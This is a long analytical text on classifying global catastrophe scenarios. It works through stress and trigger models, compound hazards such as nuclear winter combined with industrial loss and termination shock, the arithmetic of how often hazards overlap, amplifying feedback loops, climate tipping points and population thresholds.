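Convergence Analysis acknowledges that its diagrams were not meant to capture slow catastrophes, feedback loops or interactions between risks. Several of the five mechanism classes depend on these, so listing a scenario's events is only the first step in classifying it.

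### Marking stress, trigger and spread

The distinction between stress and trigger comes from *Global polycrisis* (Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues, 2024). In its model, a crisis occurs only when a stress and a trigger together push a system out of its stable state. Stresses build up over years or decades, while triggers take days or months. The model's diagram joins the two with a multiplication sign because the trigger multiplies the effect of the stress.

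Lawrence and colleagues picture a system as a ball in a valley. Stress makes the valley shallower, so a smaller push will knock the ball out. In the 2008 financial crisis, the stresses included opaque investments tied to overvalued houses, and the trigger was the failure of the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

In the false-alarm war, the stresses are hostile relations between the two governments and missiles ready to launch on warning. The trigger is the false report. If relations were good and the missiles were off alert, the same report would probably lead to worried telephone calls rather than war.

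The valley also helps explain failed recovery. A crisis ends when the ball comes to rest, but that may be in a worse place than where it started. Widespread poverty and repression, for instance, can be very stable. The analyst should therefore mark a failed recovery by looking for whatever keeps the survivors in their new state after the original harm has passed.

For spread, the model has six ways in which one system can affect another:

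- Two systems can share a stress.
- They can share a trigger.
- A stress in one system can worsen a stress in another.
- A stress in one system can set off a trigger in another.
- A crisis in one system can add to the stresses in another or trigger a crisis there.
- Two crises that are already under way can change each other's course.

In the worked example, a crisis in international security triggers a crisis in the food system.

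The Cascade Institute's *Introduction to Polycrisis Analysis Guide* (2024) recommends drawing a domino diagram, which places stresses, triggers and crises along a timeline, and a feedback diagram, which shows how crises keep one another going. The false-alarm war needs both, because a timeline of its nine events can't show a later event feeding back into an earlier one.

Every arrow should stand for a causal link. Lawrence and colleagues criticise the World Economic Forum's risk maps because the lines on them show only which risks tend to appear together. Two risks can appear together because a third causes both, in which case a precaution meant to stop one from causing the other would achieve nothing.

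The model does not suit every scenario. A large enough asteroid would devastate even a world under no stress, and it is better then to leave the stress blank than to invent one. The model also has no separate place for a failed response, so the analyst has to add it. The three defence layers of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues are a good reminder to do so.

### Why each link needs its own class

Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, describe three patterns in global crises:

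- In a long fuse big bang, stress builds up slowly until it exceeds the system's capacity to cope, and the system then changes suddenly.
- In simultaneous stresses, two or more stresses combine within one system.
- In a ramifying cascade, a shock to one part of a tightly connected network spreads to its neighbours and then to distant parts.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues' account of the 2008 crisis contains all three. Over many years, credit became cheaper and oil supplies tightened. Oil then rose from $90 to nearly $150 a barrel between January and June. When American petrol passed $4 a gallon, many people in distant suburbs could no longer afford both their mortgages and their long drives to work. Defaults soared, investments backed by those mortgages lost value, and after Lehman Brothers failed, banks stopped dealing with partners whose finances they could not judge. Homer-Dixon and colleagues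 acknowledge that researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis, so the part about petrol is a hypothesis.

They also say that the patterns rarely occur alone. This is a strong reason to classify each link in a scenario rather than the scenario as a whole. Filing the 2008 financial crisis under "ramifying cascade" would leave out the years in which the stress built up, when regulators had the most time to act.

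Classifying each link also narrows disagreements. Two analysts who disagree about whether the false-alarm war is a technical error may still agree that a fault produced the report and that something else produced the famine.

The number of links depends on how finely the analyst divides the events, so it would be meaningless to call a scenario 40% feedback loop because two of its five links are loops.

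### A test question for each class

Each test is a question about what would have happened if one thing had been different. "Survivable" here means that the chosen end state would not have followed.

| Class | Question | Answer that puts the link in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal combination | Would either hazard or condition alone have been survivable? | Yes, each of them |
| Feedback loop | If the effect could not strengthen its own cause, would the harm have stayed much smaller? | Yes |
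| Small trigger | Would the same event have done little damage to a system that was not under stress? | Yes |
| Technical error | Would the next event still have happened if the system had worked as its designers and operators intended? | No |
| Control problem | If those responsible had been able to steer, correct or stop the system, would they have prevented the next event? | Yes |

The test for lethal combinations should cover only hazards and harmful conditions, not the normal state of the world, because almost every event has more than one necessary condition. A fire needs both fuel and oxygen, for example, but the oxygen in ordinary air is not a hazard.

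The tests can also fail when either of two stresses would be enough to cause the outcome. Removing one then changes nothing, and a careless analyst might conclude that neither matters. Removing both avoids this mistake. Homer-Dixon and colleagues distinguish such stresses from those that are all necessary. An outbreak of a mosquito-borne disease, for example, needs both the pathogen and the mosquito. Many real cases involve both kinds of stress. A faulty sensor and a misread military exercise could each produce a false report, but either could start the war only if missiles were on alert.

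Applied to the false-alarm war, the tests give these results:

| Link | Stage | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault produces a report of an attack | Trigger | Technical error | A system that worked as intended would have reported nothing. |
| The report leads to a launch | Trigger meets background stress | Small trigger | In calmer times, officers would have had time to find the mistake. |
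| Leaders learn of the mistake, but the missiles still arrive | Failed response | Control problem | Leaders who could recall the missiles would do so. |
| The first strikes grow into a full-scale war | Spread | Feedback loop | Without retaliation, the war would have ended with the first strikes. |
| Burning cities cool the planet and harvests fail | Spread | None | This is ordinary physical cause and effect. |
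| Failed harvests empty the markets of importing countries | Spread | Feedback loop | Each export ban raises prices, which pushes other governments to ban exports too. |
| Empty markets lead to mass starvation | Failed response | Lethal combination or none | The answer depends on the amount of soot. |
| The survivors dwindle to nobody | Failed recovery | Feedback loop | Smaller groups cooperate less well, and so shrink further. |

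The five classes do not cover every step in a scenario. The link from burning cities to failed harvests fits none of them, and forcing it into one would add nothing, because the useful questions about it concern smoke and crops.

The starvation link in the scenario has two causes, poor harvests and the end of trade. Xia and colleagues estimated that if trade stopped but harvests stayed normal, countries could still feed about 95% of people from their own production. With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if countries shared it equally, people ate all the grain now grown for livestock, and households wasted nothing. Together, the two causes leave 2.5 billion people without food, though neither would have to cause starvation on that scale by itself. This makes them a lethal combination if the end state is a global catastrophe.

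With 150 million tonnes of soot, the same link fails the test. The world's food supply would fall by more than 70% even if households wasted nothing, so the cooling alone would be enough to kill most people, even if the remaining food were shared.

### When one label is required

A database or government register may have room for only one class per scenario. The main class should then be that of the link whose removal lowers the risk most. This is the link with the largest R − Rᵢ, where R is the probability of the end state and Rᵢ is the probability that remains after removing link i.

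If a chain had no alternative routes, this rule would produce a tie, because breaking any link would prevent the end state. But there are usually other routes. Even if the sensor had worked, for example, two hostile governments might still have gone to war over something else a month later.

Suppose an analyst imagines 100 histories in which a false alarm leads to collapse (the numbers here are invented to show the method). Preventing the fault averts collapse in 60 of them, because in the other 40 a different incident starts the war. Removing the link between the report and the launch, by easing the tension and taking the missiles off alert, averts it in 85, because most other incidents become harmless too. Stopping the export bans averts it in only 20, because the harvests are usually too poor for trade to make up the difference. The main class is therefore small trigger, although most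 people would probably have said technical error.

A second analyst studies the same war but fixes extinction as the end state. The famine leaves many survivors, so the second list must include the step in which they gradually die out. Arnscheidt and colleagues describe how this might happen, though they stress that any reasoning about life after a collapse is speculative. Without industrial farming, the population would be much smaller and perhaps split into isolated groups. Below a certain size, a group could no longer cooperate well enough to sustain itself, and that size may be much larger than the minimum required by genetics alone.

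Suppose the second analyst imagines 100 histories that end in extinction. Taking the missiles off alert would again prevent 85 of them. But keeping the surviving groups large and connected works however the war began and would prevent 95, so the main class is now feedback loop.

Both analysts have applied the rule correctly. They agree about the sensors, missiles and crops, and would realize this as soon as they compared their end states. A register should therefore record the end state next to the label, as in "small trigger (collapse)" and "feedback loop (extinction)".

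The rule does not account for cost, and it is based on removing each link completely, which is rarely possible. The main class is therefore not necessarily the best place to spend money. The estimates will also be rough, so if the estimates for two links are close, as 85 and 95 arguably are, giving both labels is more honest.

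## Combinations of hazards that are deadly only together

In the false-alarm war with 47 million tonnes of soot, poor harvests and closed borders form a lethal combination, and the war causes both. Other combinations, such as an asteroid strike during a pandemic, would happen only by coincidence. An analyst who labels a scenario a lethal combination should also note why the hazards would occur together, because the reason largely determines how likely the combination is and how people could prevent it.

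### Four ways for hazards to combine

- **Coincidence:** hazards with separate causes happen to strike at about the same time. When COVID-19 spread, many countries in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia were already facing one of the worst locust outbreaks in decades. According to ALLFED's *Systemic, cascading, and compound risks*, a page by a group that studies how to feed people after disasters, lockdowns and locusts together strained food supplies far more than either would have alone.
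- **Causation:** one hazard brings about another, as when an undersea earthquake sets off a tsunami. A single event can also cause two hazards at once.
- **Weakened defences:** one hazard makes the next more damaging, though not necessarily more likely. A pandemic would kill more people if a war had just destroyed the hospitals.
- **Joint necessity:** the harm cannot happen unless several conditions hold. A terrorist who orders the genetic material for a virus gets nowhere if the supplier screens its orders, so the attack needs both the terrorist and a careless supplier.

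When one hazard causes another, the pair is easy to mistake for a lethal combination. Suppose climate change raised international tensions and so led to a war that killed everyone. Climate change would have made extinction more likely, but this is not a lethal combination, because the war would have been enough by itself.

Climate scientists have a similar classification. *A typology of compound weather and climate events* (Zscheischler et al., 2020) distinguishes the four types below. The examples come from *Why research on compounding weather and climate hazards is important*, by the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes.

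| Type | Example | Closest of the four forms |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditioned: an existing condition makes a hazard worse | Heavy rain floods wet soil but not dry soil | Weakened defences |
| Multivariate: several drivers or hazards produce the damage | Wind, fuel, dryness and low humidity together produce a fire | Joint necessity |
| Temporally compounding: hazards follow one another | Several tropical cyclones hit the same region | Any except joint necessity |
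| Spatially compounding: hazards in connected places add up | The jet stream brings heatwaves and storms to different regions at once | Causation, through a shared cause |

The weather types mostly describe when and where hazards coincide, while the four forms describe why. Two cyclones a month apart are temporally compounding whether or not they are related. Knowing the time and place may be enough for planning flood defences, but an estimate of how often two global hazards will coincide depends on why they do.

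The four forms leave out location, which matters a great deal for food. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) points out that five countries grow most of the world's wheat, maize, rice and soya beans. It cites an estimate of an 80% chance that simultaneous failures in several major growing regions will cut global yields by 10% or more at some point this century.

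### How often would two hazards overlap?

If two unrelated hazards each have a 1% chance of striking in any year, the chance that both strike in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. That is once in 10,000 years on average, which makes combinations look negligible.

The figure changes if the hazards are related. When each has the same yearly probability p, and ρ is the correlation between them, the probability of both is:

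P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two hazards each have a 1% chance of occurring in a given year and their correlation is 0.1, the chance of both in the same year is about 0.11%, eleven times what it would be if they were independent. For rare events, even a correlation of 0.1 is a strong claim, because it means that in a year with one of the hazards, the chance of the other rises from 1% to about 11%.

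Dependence matters even more when the hazards are rarer. If each has a yearly probability of 0.1%, the same correlation raises the chance of both occurring in the same year from one in a million to about one in 10,000.

The single-year product also leaves out duration. Two disasters do not have to begin in the same year to do their damage together. The second only has to arrive before the world has recovered from the first. For unrelated hazards A and B, overlaps begin at a yearly rate of roughly:

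rate of A × rate of B × (recovery time from A + recovery time from B)

If two independent hazards, A and B, each have a 1% chance of striking in a given year and each leaves the world weakened for ten years, there is roughly a 10% chance at any time that the world is still recovering from A. The chance that B strikes during that recovery is therefore about 0.1% a year. The opposite order adds another 0.1%, for a total of 0.2% a year. Over a century, the chance of at least one overlap is about one in six, compared with one in a hundred if both hazards had to strike in the same year.

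Ten years is a reasonable figure for some hazards. *Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (2025) simulated maize production after nuclear wars of different sizes and found that it took 7 to 12 years to recover. If B were a pandemic from which the world recovered in two years, the rate would fall to 0.12%. Faster recovery therefore reduces the risk of overlaps even if neither hazard becomes rarer.

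Hazards can overlap without bringing humanity close to collapse, though, as the 1918 influenza pandemic and the First World War did. The risk from lethal combinations is therefore the rate of overlaps multiplied by the share that would be lethal. If that share were one in a hundred, the 0.2% annual rate of overlaps would imply a risk of 0.002% a year.

### A cooling programme that stops

The clearest case of dependence comes from *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013), which studies stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The injections might cost as little as several billion dollars a year. The particles fall out within about five years, so someone would have to keep replacing them. If the injections stopped, the warming they had been masking would return at about 2°C per decade in computer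 simulations, ten times the rate of warming when the paper came out. The temperature would rise faster if more greenhouse gas had built up in the meantime.

Governments would have strong reasons to keep the programme going, so Baum and colleagues looked for something that could stop it anyway and settled on a collapse of society, caused for instance by a pandemic or a nuclear war. If a single country ran the programme, a local disaster might be enough to stop it, but other countries could take over the injections and phase them out gradually. If a broad coalition ran it, the collapse would have to be far worse than either world war, since both wars left major industrial countries capable of continuing such a programme.

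Many farming communities could survive such a collapse by working the land by hand. Rapid warming would make this much harder. A few very hot days at the wrong time can ruin a harvest, although farmers could prepare for that by storing food in good years. A bigger problem is that they might not know what to plant, because the climate would keep changing and the scientists who could have predicted the changes would be gone. Even if they knew, they might not have the right seeds.

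Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction. They called their account a crude attempt because almost nothing was known about how a society would cope with such warming after a collapse.

Three of the four forms apply here, all except coincidence. The collapse causes the warming, it weakens the people who must live through the warming, and there would be no sudden warming without both the collapse and the cooling programme. Once the programme is running, a large enough collapse almost guarantees sudden warming. If each had a yearly probability of 0.1%, to use invented numbers, the chance of both would be close to 0.1%. An analyst who treated them as independent would put it at one in a million, about a thousand times too low.

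If a nuclear war caused the collapse, the two hazards would partly cancel out at first, because soot would cool the planet while the particles were disappearing. Once the soot cleared too, survivors who had adapted to a nuclear winter would face rapid warming.

The programme might still be worthwhile. Baum and colleagues argue that the decision depends mainly on whether it would raise or lower the overall probability of permanently losing advanced civilisation. They assume that a collapse would be worse with the programme than without it, but acknowledge that a society spared decades of climate damage might be stronger when the collapse came.

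Researchers now call the sudden return of warming "termination shock". Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that it was much less likely than people had assumed. They thought that if a few powerful countries ran the programme together and kept backup equipment, only the most extreme catastrophes could stop it. This is a good answer to worries about terrorism or a change of government, but not to the double catastrophe, which begins with that kind of extreme event. *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* describes a continuing debate about how serious and how manageable a termination shock would be.

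### Losing sunlight and industry together

A nuclear war could damage farming in two ways, by cooling the planet and by cutting off the fuel, fertiliser and machinery that modern farms depend on. In the 1980s, SCOPE's *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, an international scientific assessment, examined both effects and warned that together they might leave up to a hemisphere with little or no agricultural production.

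Recent models estimate each loss separately. In the maize simulation, 150 million tonnes of soot reduced production by 80%. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how far yields of four staple crops would fall if electricity failed worldwide but the climate stayed normal. They would fall by 15–37% in the first year, while stocks of fuel and fertiliser lasted, and by 35–48% after that. Parts of Europe and the Americas would lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less because their farms use fewer industrial inputs.

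If the losses simply multiplied, 10–13% of normal maize production would remain. The real figure could be higher, because losing fertiliser may matter little to plants already stunted by cold. It could also be lower, because many ways of coping with the cold require industry. *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses* (Blouin, Rivers and colleagues, 2025) estimates that changing which crops grow where could roughly double food production in the worst years, but this would be much harder without fuel to move the seed.

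Monteiro, Hinge and colleagues (2025), in *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry*, modelled both losses at once. They assumed 150 million tonnes of soot and no fertiliser, with animals pulling the ploughs. Farmers could eventually grow enough wheat for 80% of humanity's calorie needs. But the working animals would eat a quarter of the wheat, and without trade much of the rest could not reach people who needed it. Together, these two problems would reduce the share of needs met to 30%.

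The earlier study *Feeding everyone if the sun is obscured and industry is disabled* (Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues, 2017) was far more optimistic, concluding that it was technically possible to feed everyone with minimal preparation. People would press edible material out of dead leaves, grow mushrooms on logs and plant hardy crops from the Tibetan plateau in the tropics. But the calculations left out economics and politics, assumed that all ships would still be available, and were accurate only to within a factor of ten. They show that starvation isn't physically inevitable, but fall far short of showing that people would avoid it.

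Denkenberger and colleagues also estimated how likely the combination is. They put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 1% a year and supposed that 1% of such wars would destroy both industry and agriculture, which gives 0.01% a year, or roughly 1% over the century. Some research supports the first number, but the second is only an assumption. Raising the second to 10% would make the result ten times higher.

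Blouin, Jehn and Denkenberger (2024) provide some evidence on that assumption in *Global Industrial Disruption Following Nuclear War*. They estimate that a war between the United States and Russia would directly destroy only 3% of the world's industry, but that broken supply chains could reduce global output by 25%. A large war would therefore probably cause some loss of industry along with the cold. A total loss would require something more, such as high-altitude nuclear explosions that disabled electrical grids. Denkenberger co-wrote all the studies in this group except the maize simulation and SCOPE's assessment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

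If nobody had prepared, 150 million tonnes of soot would cause a collapse on its own, as in the false-alarm war. Soot and the loss of industry are a lethal combination only if most people could have survived the soot with industry intact, either because there was less soot or because governments were ready to move crops and produce other foods. These two hazards can therefore become a lethal combination as the world gets better at surviving one of them.

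### Chains that end in extinction

Famine on this scale would still leave survivors. *A Singular Chain of Events* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009) describes a scenario in which a series of disasters kills everyone. First, several events sharply reduce the population within a few years. Civilisation and technology then regress, and more people die. Finally, the remaining humans face global environmental changes they are unprepared for, and the last person suffocates by the year 3000. This combination is deadly mainly through weakened defences, since the early disasters destroy the knowledge and equipment that people would need later.

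Although Tonn and MacGregor were free to choose any disasters, their scenario still took nearly a thousand years to reach human extinction. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) read the scenario as evidence that extinction is hard to reach without one decisive event. They found this compelling, though they noted that disasters without precedent are difficult to assess. A small group can sometimes recover. For example, as few as 70 people may have founded the original human population of the Americas. Published estimates of the minimum population that could last for many generations range from 150 to 40,000, and below some size a group's decline can cause further decline.

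The essay *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction (within decades)?* estimates that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, meaning at least 99.999% of people have died. Its author stresses that this is a best guess, and that a damaged environment would make survival harder.

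Whether two disasters could reduce humanity that far depends on who survives each one. Suppose each spares 1% of the population. If surviving one has no bearing on surviving the other, about 800,000 people are left. If the same remote islands escape both, there could be 80 million. But if the places that escape one suffer most from the other, there could be almost nobody. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on regional resilience and found no place safe from every kind of global catastrophe. Australia did best, but it would still need continued trade. Isolation helps keep out a pandemic but hurts a country that must import fuel or medicine.

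The journal issue that published Tonn and MacGregor's scenario included others. Goux-Baudiment (2009), in *Tomorrow will die*, also thought that almost no single event could end the species but that a chain of events might. Carpenter and Bishop (2009), in *The seventh mass extinction*, described global warming, then the release of deadly engineered organisms, then an impact from space, all by about 2080.

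The last link in Carpenter and Bishop's chain is the weakest, because the earlier disasters don't make an asteroid impact more likely. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the chance that an asteroid more than 1 km across will hit the Earth in the next century. If the chain needs an asteroid of that size, the whole scenario can't be more likely than the impact. However, a smaller and more common asteroid might be enough to wipe out a population that the earlier disasters had already weakened.

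### Evidence from other species

Other species often face several threats at once. Habitat loss and poaching both endanger rhinos. The black-footed ferret of North America nearly died out because it lost its habitat while hunting and plague killed the prairie dogs it eats. Either loss alone might have left enough ferrets for the species to recover.

These cases show that threats can together cause extinction even when no single one is decisive. They provide little evidence about how likely this is for humans, because habitat loss and hunting are not serious dangers to a species of more than 8 billion that lives in almost every environment and can change its plans. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. He knows of no credible account in which a natural pandemic is the main cause of human extinction, but thinks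 disease could plausibly contribute. Even for engineered pathogens, he thinks the most plausible route to extinction may be in combination with other factors.

But humans are worse off than the comparison suggests in two ways. Unlike ferrets, most people depend on food and energy from far away, so damage in one region can harm people in another. People also bred the last ferrets in captivity, and no one outside our species could do the same for us.

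### Are joint catastrophes too unlikely to matter?

A sceptic can make a good case that lethal combinations of hazards are very unlikely. Rare events seldom coincide, and long chains of them are rarer still. A chain of five steps, each with a 10% chance, has a probability of 1 in 100,000. Adding detail to a story tends to make it more convincing, even though every extra step makes it less probable. The long survival of humans and their ancestors also suggests that the natural risk is low. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation from that record which puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000. Since eruptions, droughts and diseases must sometimes have overlapped, the estimate already includes many natural coincidences.

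The main reply is that the steps are often related. Suppose the first step still has a 10% chance, but each of the four later steps has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chain's probability is then 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6%, more than 600 times the sceptic's figure. The historical record is also less reassuring than it looks, because early humans did not depend on electrical grids. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Seth Baum's warning that the record does not account for how natural hazards might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation.

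This reply works only when someone can explain how the hazards are connected. There is such an explanation for a war that blocks sunlight and breaks supply chains, and for a collapse that stops a cooling programme, but not for Carpenter and Bishop's asteroid. Connections can also make a combination less dangerous. For example, people who have lived through one famine may store more food before the next. So the sceptic is mostly right about coincidences, but mostly wrong about hazards that share a cause or follow from one another.

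### Signs that a combination is only a list

Many scenarios name several disasters without really combining them. Some warning signs are:

- One hazard does all the work, as when a scenario adds a pandemic to a nuclear winter that would lead to the end state anyway.
- The hazards could come in any order, and nobody has explained why this makes no difference. In the double catastrophe the order is essential, because an intact society that stopped the injections could simply start them again.
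- There are no recovery times. Two disasters thirty years apart do not overlap if the world recovers from each in ten.
- Every interaction makes things worse. A careful account would also look for hazards that offset each other, as soot and warming do for a while.
- An important step has no content. In the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Extinction scenarios 2075*, which belong to Trond Undheim's work on cascading risks, the decisive blast comes from "an X factor surrounding a new energy technology". Nobody can estimate the probability of an X factor, or work out how to prevent one.

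## Feedback loops that make a harm grow by itself

In the false-alarm war, each export ban raises the price of food, which gives other governments a reason to ban exports too. The shortage can get worse without anything else going wrong. Loops like this are common, and most stop long before they threaten many people. The dangerous ones are strong and run faster than people can respond, and nothing limits them until the damage is very large.

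### Amplifying and stabilising loops

Feedback occurs when the state of a system goes on to affect that same state, directly or through other variables. A causal loop diagram shows this as a circle of arrows. In the notation that Arnscheidt and colleagues use, a plus sign on an arrow means that a change in the first variable moves the second in the same direction, and a minus sign means that it moves the second in the opposite direction. The export bans form a loop with three arrows:

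- food prices → export bans (+)
- export bans → grain on the world market (−)
- grain on the world market → food prices (−)

A loop is amplifying if it has an even number of minus signs and stabilising if it has an odd number. This loop has two, so a rise in prices leads to a further rise. High prices also encourage farmers to plant more, which leads to bigger harvests and lower prices. That second loop has one minus sign, so it is stabilising, but it takes a growing season, while a government can ban exports overnight.

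Scientists often call amplifying feedback "positive" and stabilising feedback "negative", whether the results are good or bad. Stabilising feedback can trap a system in a bad state, but this class covers only amplifying loops, because only they make a harm grow.

### How much a loop multiplies a change

Suppose a poor harvest adds $100 to the price of a tonne of rice, and each price rise leads to export bans that raise the price again by a fraction f of that rise. If f is 0.5, the first round of bans adds $50, the next adds $25, and so on. The additions shrink towards zero, and the total increase approaches $200.

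In general, the total change consists of the initial change plus whatever the loop adds, and the loop adds f times the total:

total change = initial change + f × total change

Rearranging this gives the gain formula:

total change = initial change / (1 − f)

When f is 0.5, the loop doubles the initial change, and when f is 0.9, it multiplies that change by ten. When f is 1, each round adds as much as the one before, so the total keeps growing and the formula divides by zero.

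When f is above 1, each round is larger than the last and the formula is no longer valid. For example, if f were 1.5, the formula would wrongly turn a $100 rise into a $200 fall. The formula also assumes that the loop has had time to finish and that f stays the same as the change grows. The second assumption is usually reasonable only for small changes.

By the same formula, f is the share of the final change that the loop contributed, so it can be estimated from past events. Will Martin and Kym Anderson calculated that governments' attempts to shield their own consumers caused about 45% of the rise in world rice prices between 2006 and 2008. If all of that came through the loop, f was 0.45 and the loop multiplied the original rise by about 1.8. The higher prices hurt many poor people, but the loop was far from running away.

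The total harm from a loop is hardest to estimate when f is close to 1. Raising f from 0.5 to 0.55 increases the total by about a tenth, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. An analyst who knows only that a loop is "strong" therefore knows very little about how much damage it would do.

### Replicators

In an epidemic, f is the average number of people each case infects, which epidemiologists call the reproduction number. If it stays at 0.9, one imported case leads on average to an outbreak of ten, as the gain formula predicts. If it is 2, the number of new cases doubles every generation. Starting from one case, generation 33 would have 2³³ cases, or about 8.6 billion, more than the number of people alive. At five days per generation, that would take less than six months.

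No epidemic can do this. As more people become immune, each case infects fewer others, so f falls. In the simplest models, an epidemic with a reproduction number of 2 starts to shrink once half the population is immune. Infections already under way bring the total to about 80% of the population, and the rest never catch the disease. Frightened people also stay at home, which lowers f sooner.

Computer worms run into limits too. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by a worm called Slammer initially doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, 33 doublings, enough to turn one infection into more than eight billion, would take under five minutes. But the worm's copies soon used up so much network capacity that they slowed one another's spread, and it infected at least 75,000 machines rather than billions.

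The doubling time indicates how long people have to respond, and the limit determines how bad the harm can get. In 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. These might grow no faster than ordinary bacteria, but the scientists worried that immune systems and the viruses that attack bacteria might fail to recognise them, which would remove two of the usual limits on growth.

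### Climate tipping and runaway warming

Without any feedback, doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 3°C. Much of the difference arises because warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and because melting snow and ice expose darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. These figures imply that f is about 0.6. If f were 0.5, the warming would be 2.4°C, and if it were 0.7, 4°C. Underestimating f by 0.1 therefore causes a larger error in the predicted warming than overestimating it by 0.1, which is one reason scientists find it hard to rule out very high warming.

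Some parts of the climate, called tipping elements, have stronger loops of their own, in which change sustains itself once warming passes a threshold. As the Greenland ice sheet melts, for example, its surface sinks into lower, warmer air and melts faster. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues identified 16 tipping elements in 2022. Their best estimate of the threshold was 1.5°C of global warming for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets, and 4°C for the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries heat to northern Europe. The uncertainty is large, with a range of 1.4°C to 8°C for the Atlantic circulation.

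The *Global Tipping Points Report* of October 2025 concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their estimated threshold of about 1.2°C of warming. It also lowered the estimated threshold for the Amazon rainforest to between 1.5°C and 2°C, taking deforestation into account.

Passing a threshold can matter long before most of the damage arrives. Armstrong McKay and colleagues estimated that Greenland's ice sheet would take about 10,000 years to disappear, and at least 1,000. Its melting would eventually raise the sea by several metres, but people would have centuries to move. The Atlantic circulation could collapse within decades, and farmers in Europe might then have only a few years to adapt to a much colder climate.

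Tipping elements also affect each other. Meltwater from Greenland weakens the Atlantic circulation, but a weaker circulation cools the area around Greenland, which protects the ice. In 2021 Nico Wunderling and colleagues simulated four linked elements several million times. In roughly a third of the runs with warming of up to 2°C, one element set off another. Their model was deliberately simple, and the strengths of its links came partly from expert judgement, so it gives better evidence that these interactions are possible than of how often they would happen.

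None of this amounts to a runaway greenhouse, in which a planet warms until its oceans evaporate, as may have happened on Venus. A planet with a very moist atmosphere can radiate at most about 280 watts per square metre into space, and a runaway occurs if it absorbs more sunlight than that. The Earth absorbs about 240. In a 2012 review, Colin Goldblatt and Andrew Watson judged that adding carbon dioxide was unlikely to trigger a full runaway even in principle, though they did not consider the physics completely settled. The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably cause a runaway in a billion years or more.

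Bostrom's "runaway global warming" therefore covers two different scenarios. One would certainly cause extinction but is very unlikely to result from human emissions. The other, severe warming that tipping elements make worse, is much more plausible but would have to kill most of its victims indirectly, probably through the food supply.

### Climate, food and social collapse

Catherine Richards, Richard Lupton and Julian Allwood mapped that route in *Re-Framing the Threat of Global Warming* (2021). They combined findings from studies based on data from contemporary societies into one causal loop diagram. It shows how climate change may damage farming and disrupt the food supply, and how this can lead to economic shocks, political instability, starvation, migration and conflict. Beard and Hobson, who reprint the study in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), stress that the danger depends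 partly on institutions designed for the present climate.

The colour of each line in the diagram shows what kind of method produced the evidence for the link, and its thickness shows how much evidence there is, not how strong the effect is. Researchers may have studied a weak link many times because the data were easy to get, and hardly studied a strong one. The evidence also comes from societies that did not collapse, so the links might behave differently under much greater stress.

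One loop an analyst could trace through such a diagram goes from poor harvests to high prices, from high prices to conflict, and from conflict back to poor harvests, since fighting drives farmers off their land. It has two minus signs, so it is amplifying. Its strength is the product of the strengths of its links. Suppose, with invented numbers, that:

- a 10% smaller harvest raises prices by 20%, a strength of 2
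- a 10% rise in prices leads to 2% more conflict, a strength of 0.2
- 10% more conflict reduces the harvest by 1%, a strength of 0.1

Then f is 2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.04, and the loop makes the original shortage only 4% worse. One weak link can make a loop nearly harmless, even if each step does cause the next.

The link from climate to conflict seems fairly weak on average. In 2019 Katharine Mach and colleagues asked 11 experts how much climate had influenced the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century. Their best estimates ranged from 3% to 20%, and they considered poverty and weak government more important. In a fragile state the links could be much stronger. A loop that adds 4% to a shortage in one country might ruin another country, so a global diagram is more useful for finding possible loops than for estimating what they would do in a particular place.

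### When a population shrinks because it is small

Most populations grow faster when they become smaller, because each member has more food and space, and this feedback loop stabilises them. In the 1930s the ecologist Warder Allee showed that small numbers could also be a disadvantage. Goldfish in a group, for example, survived longer in poisoned water than goldfish kept alone. Biologists now speak of an Allee effect when individuals do worse because too few others are around, as when they cannot find mates or defend themselves.

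A strong Allee effect creates a threshold below which the population shrinks. A common model is:

growth = s × N × (N/A − 1) × (1 − N/K)

Here N is the size of the population, A is the threshold, K is the largest population the environment can support, and s sets the overall speed of change. Suppose A is 1,000 and K is 10,000. A group of 1,200 grows until it approaches 10,000. A group of 800 shrinks, and the smaller it gets, the larger the proportion it loses each year.

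A minimum viable population is a broader idea, because it also allows for bad luck and inbreeding. In 1981, the ecologist Mark Shaffer proposed defining it as the smallest isolated population with a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A 2007 review of estimates for 212 species found a median of about 4,200 individuals. The estimates for humans range from 150 to 40,000 partly because researchers choose different periods and chances of survival.

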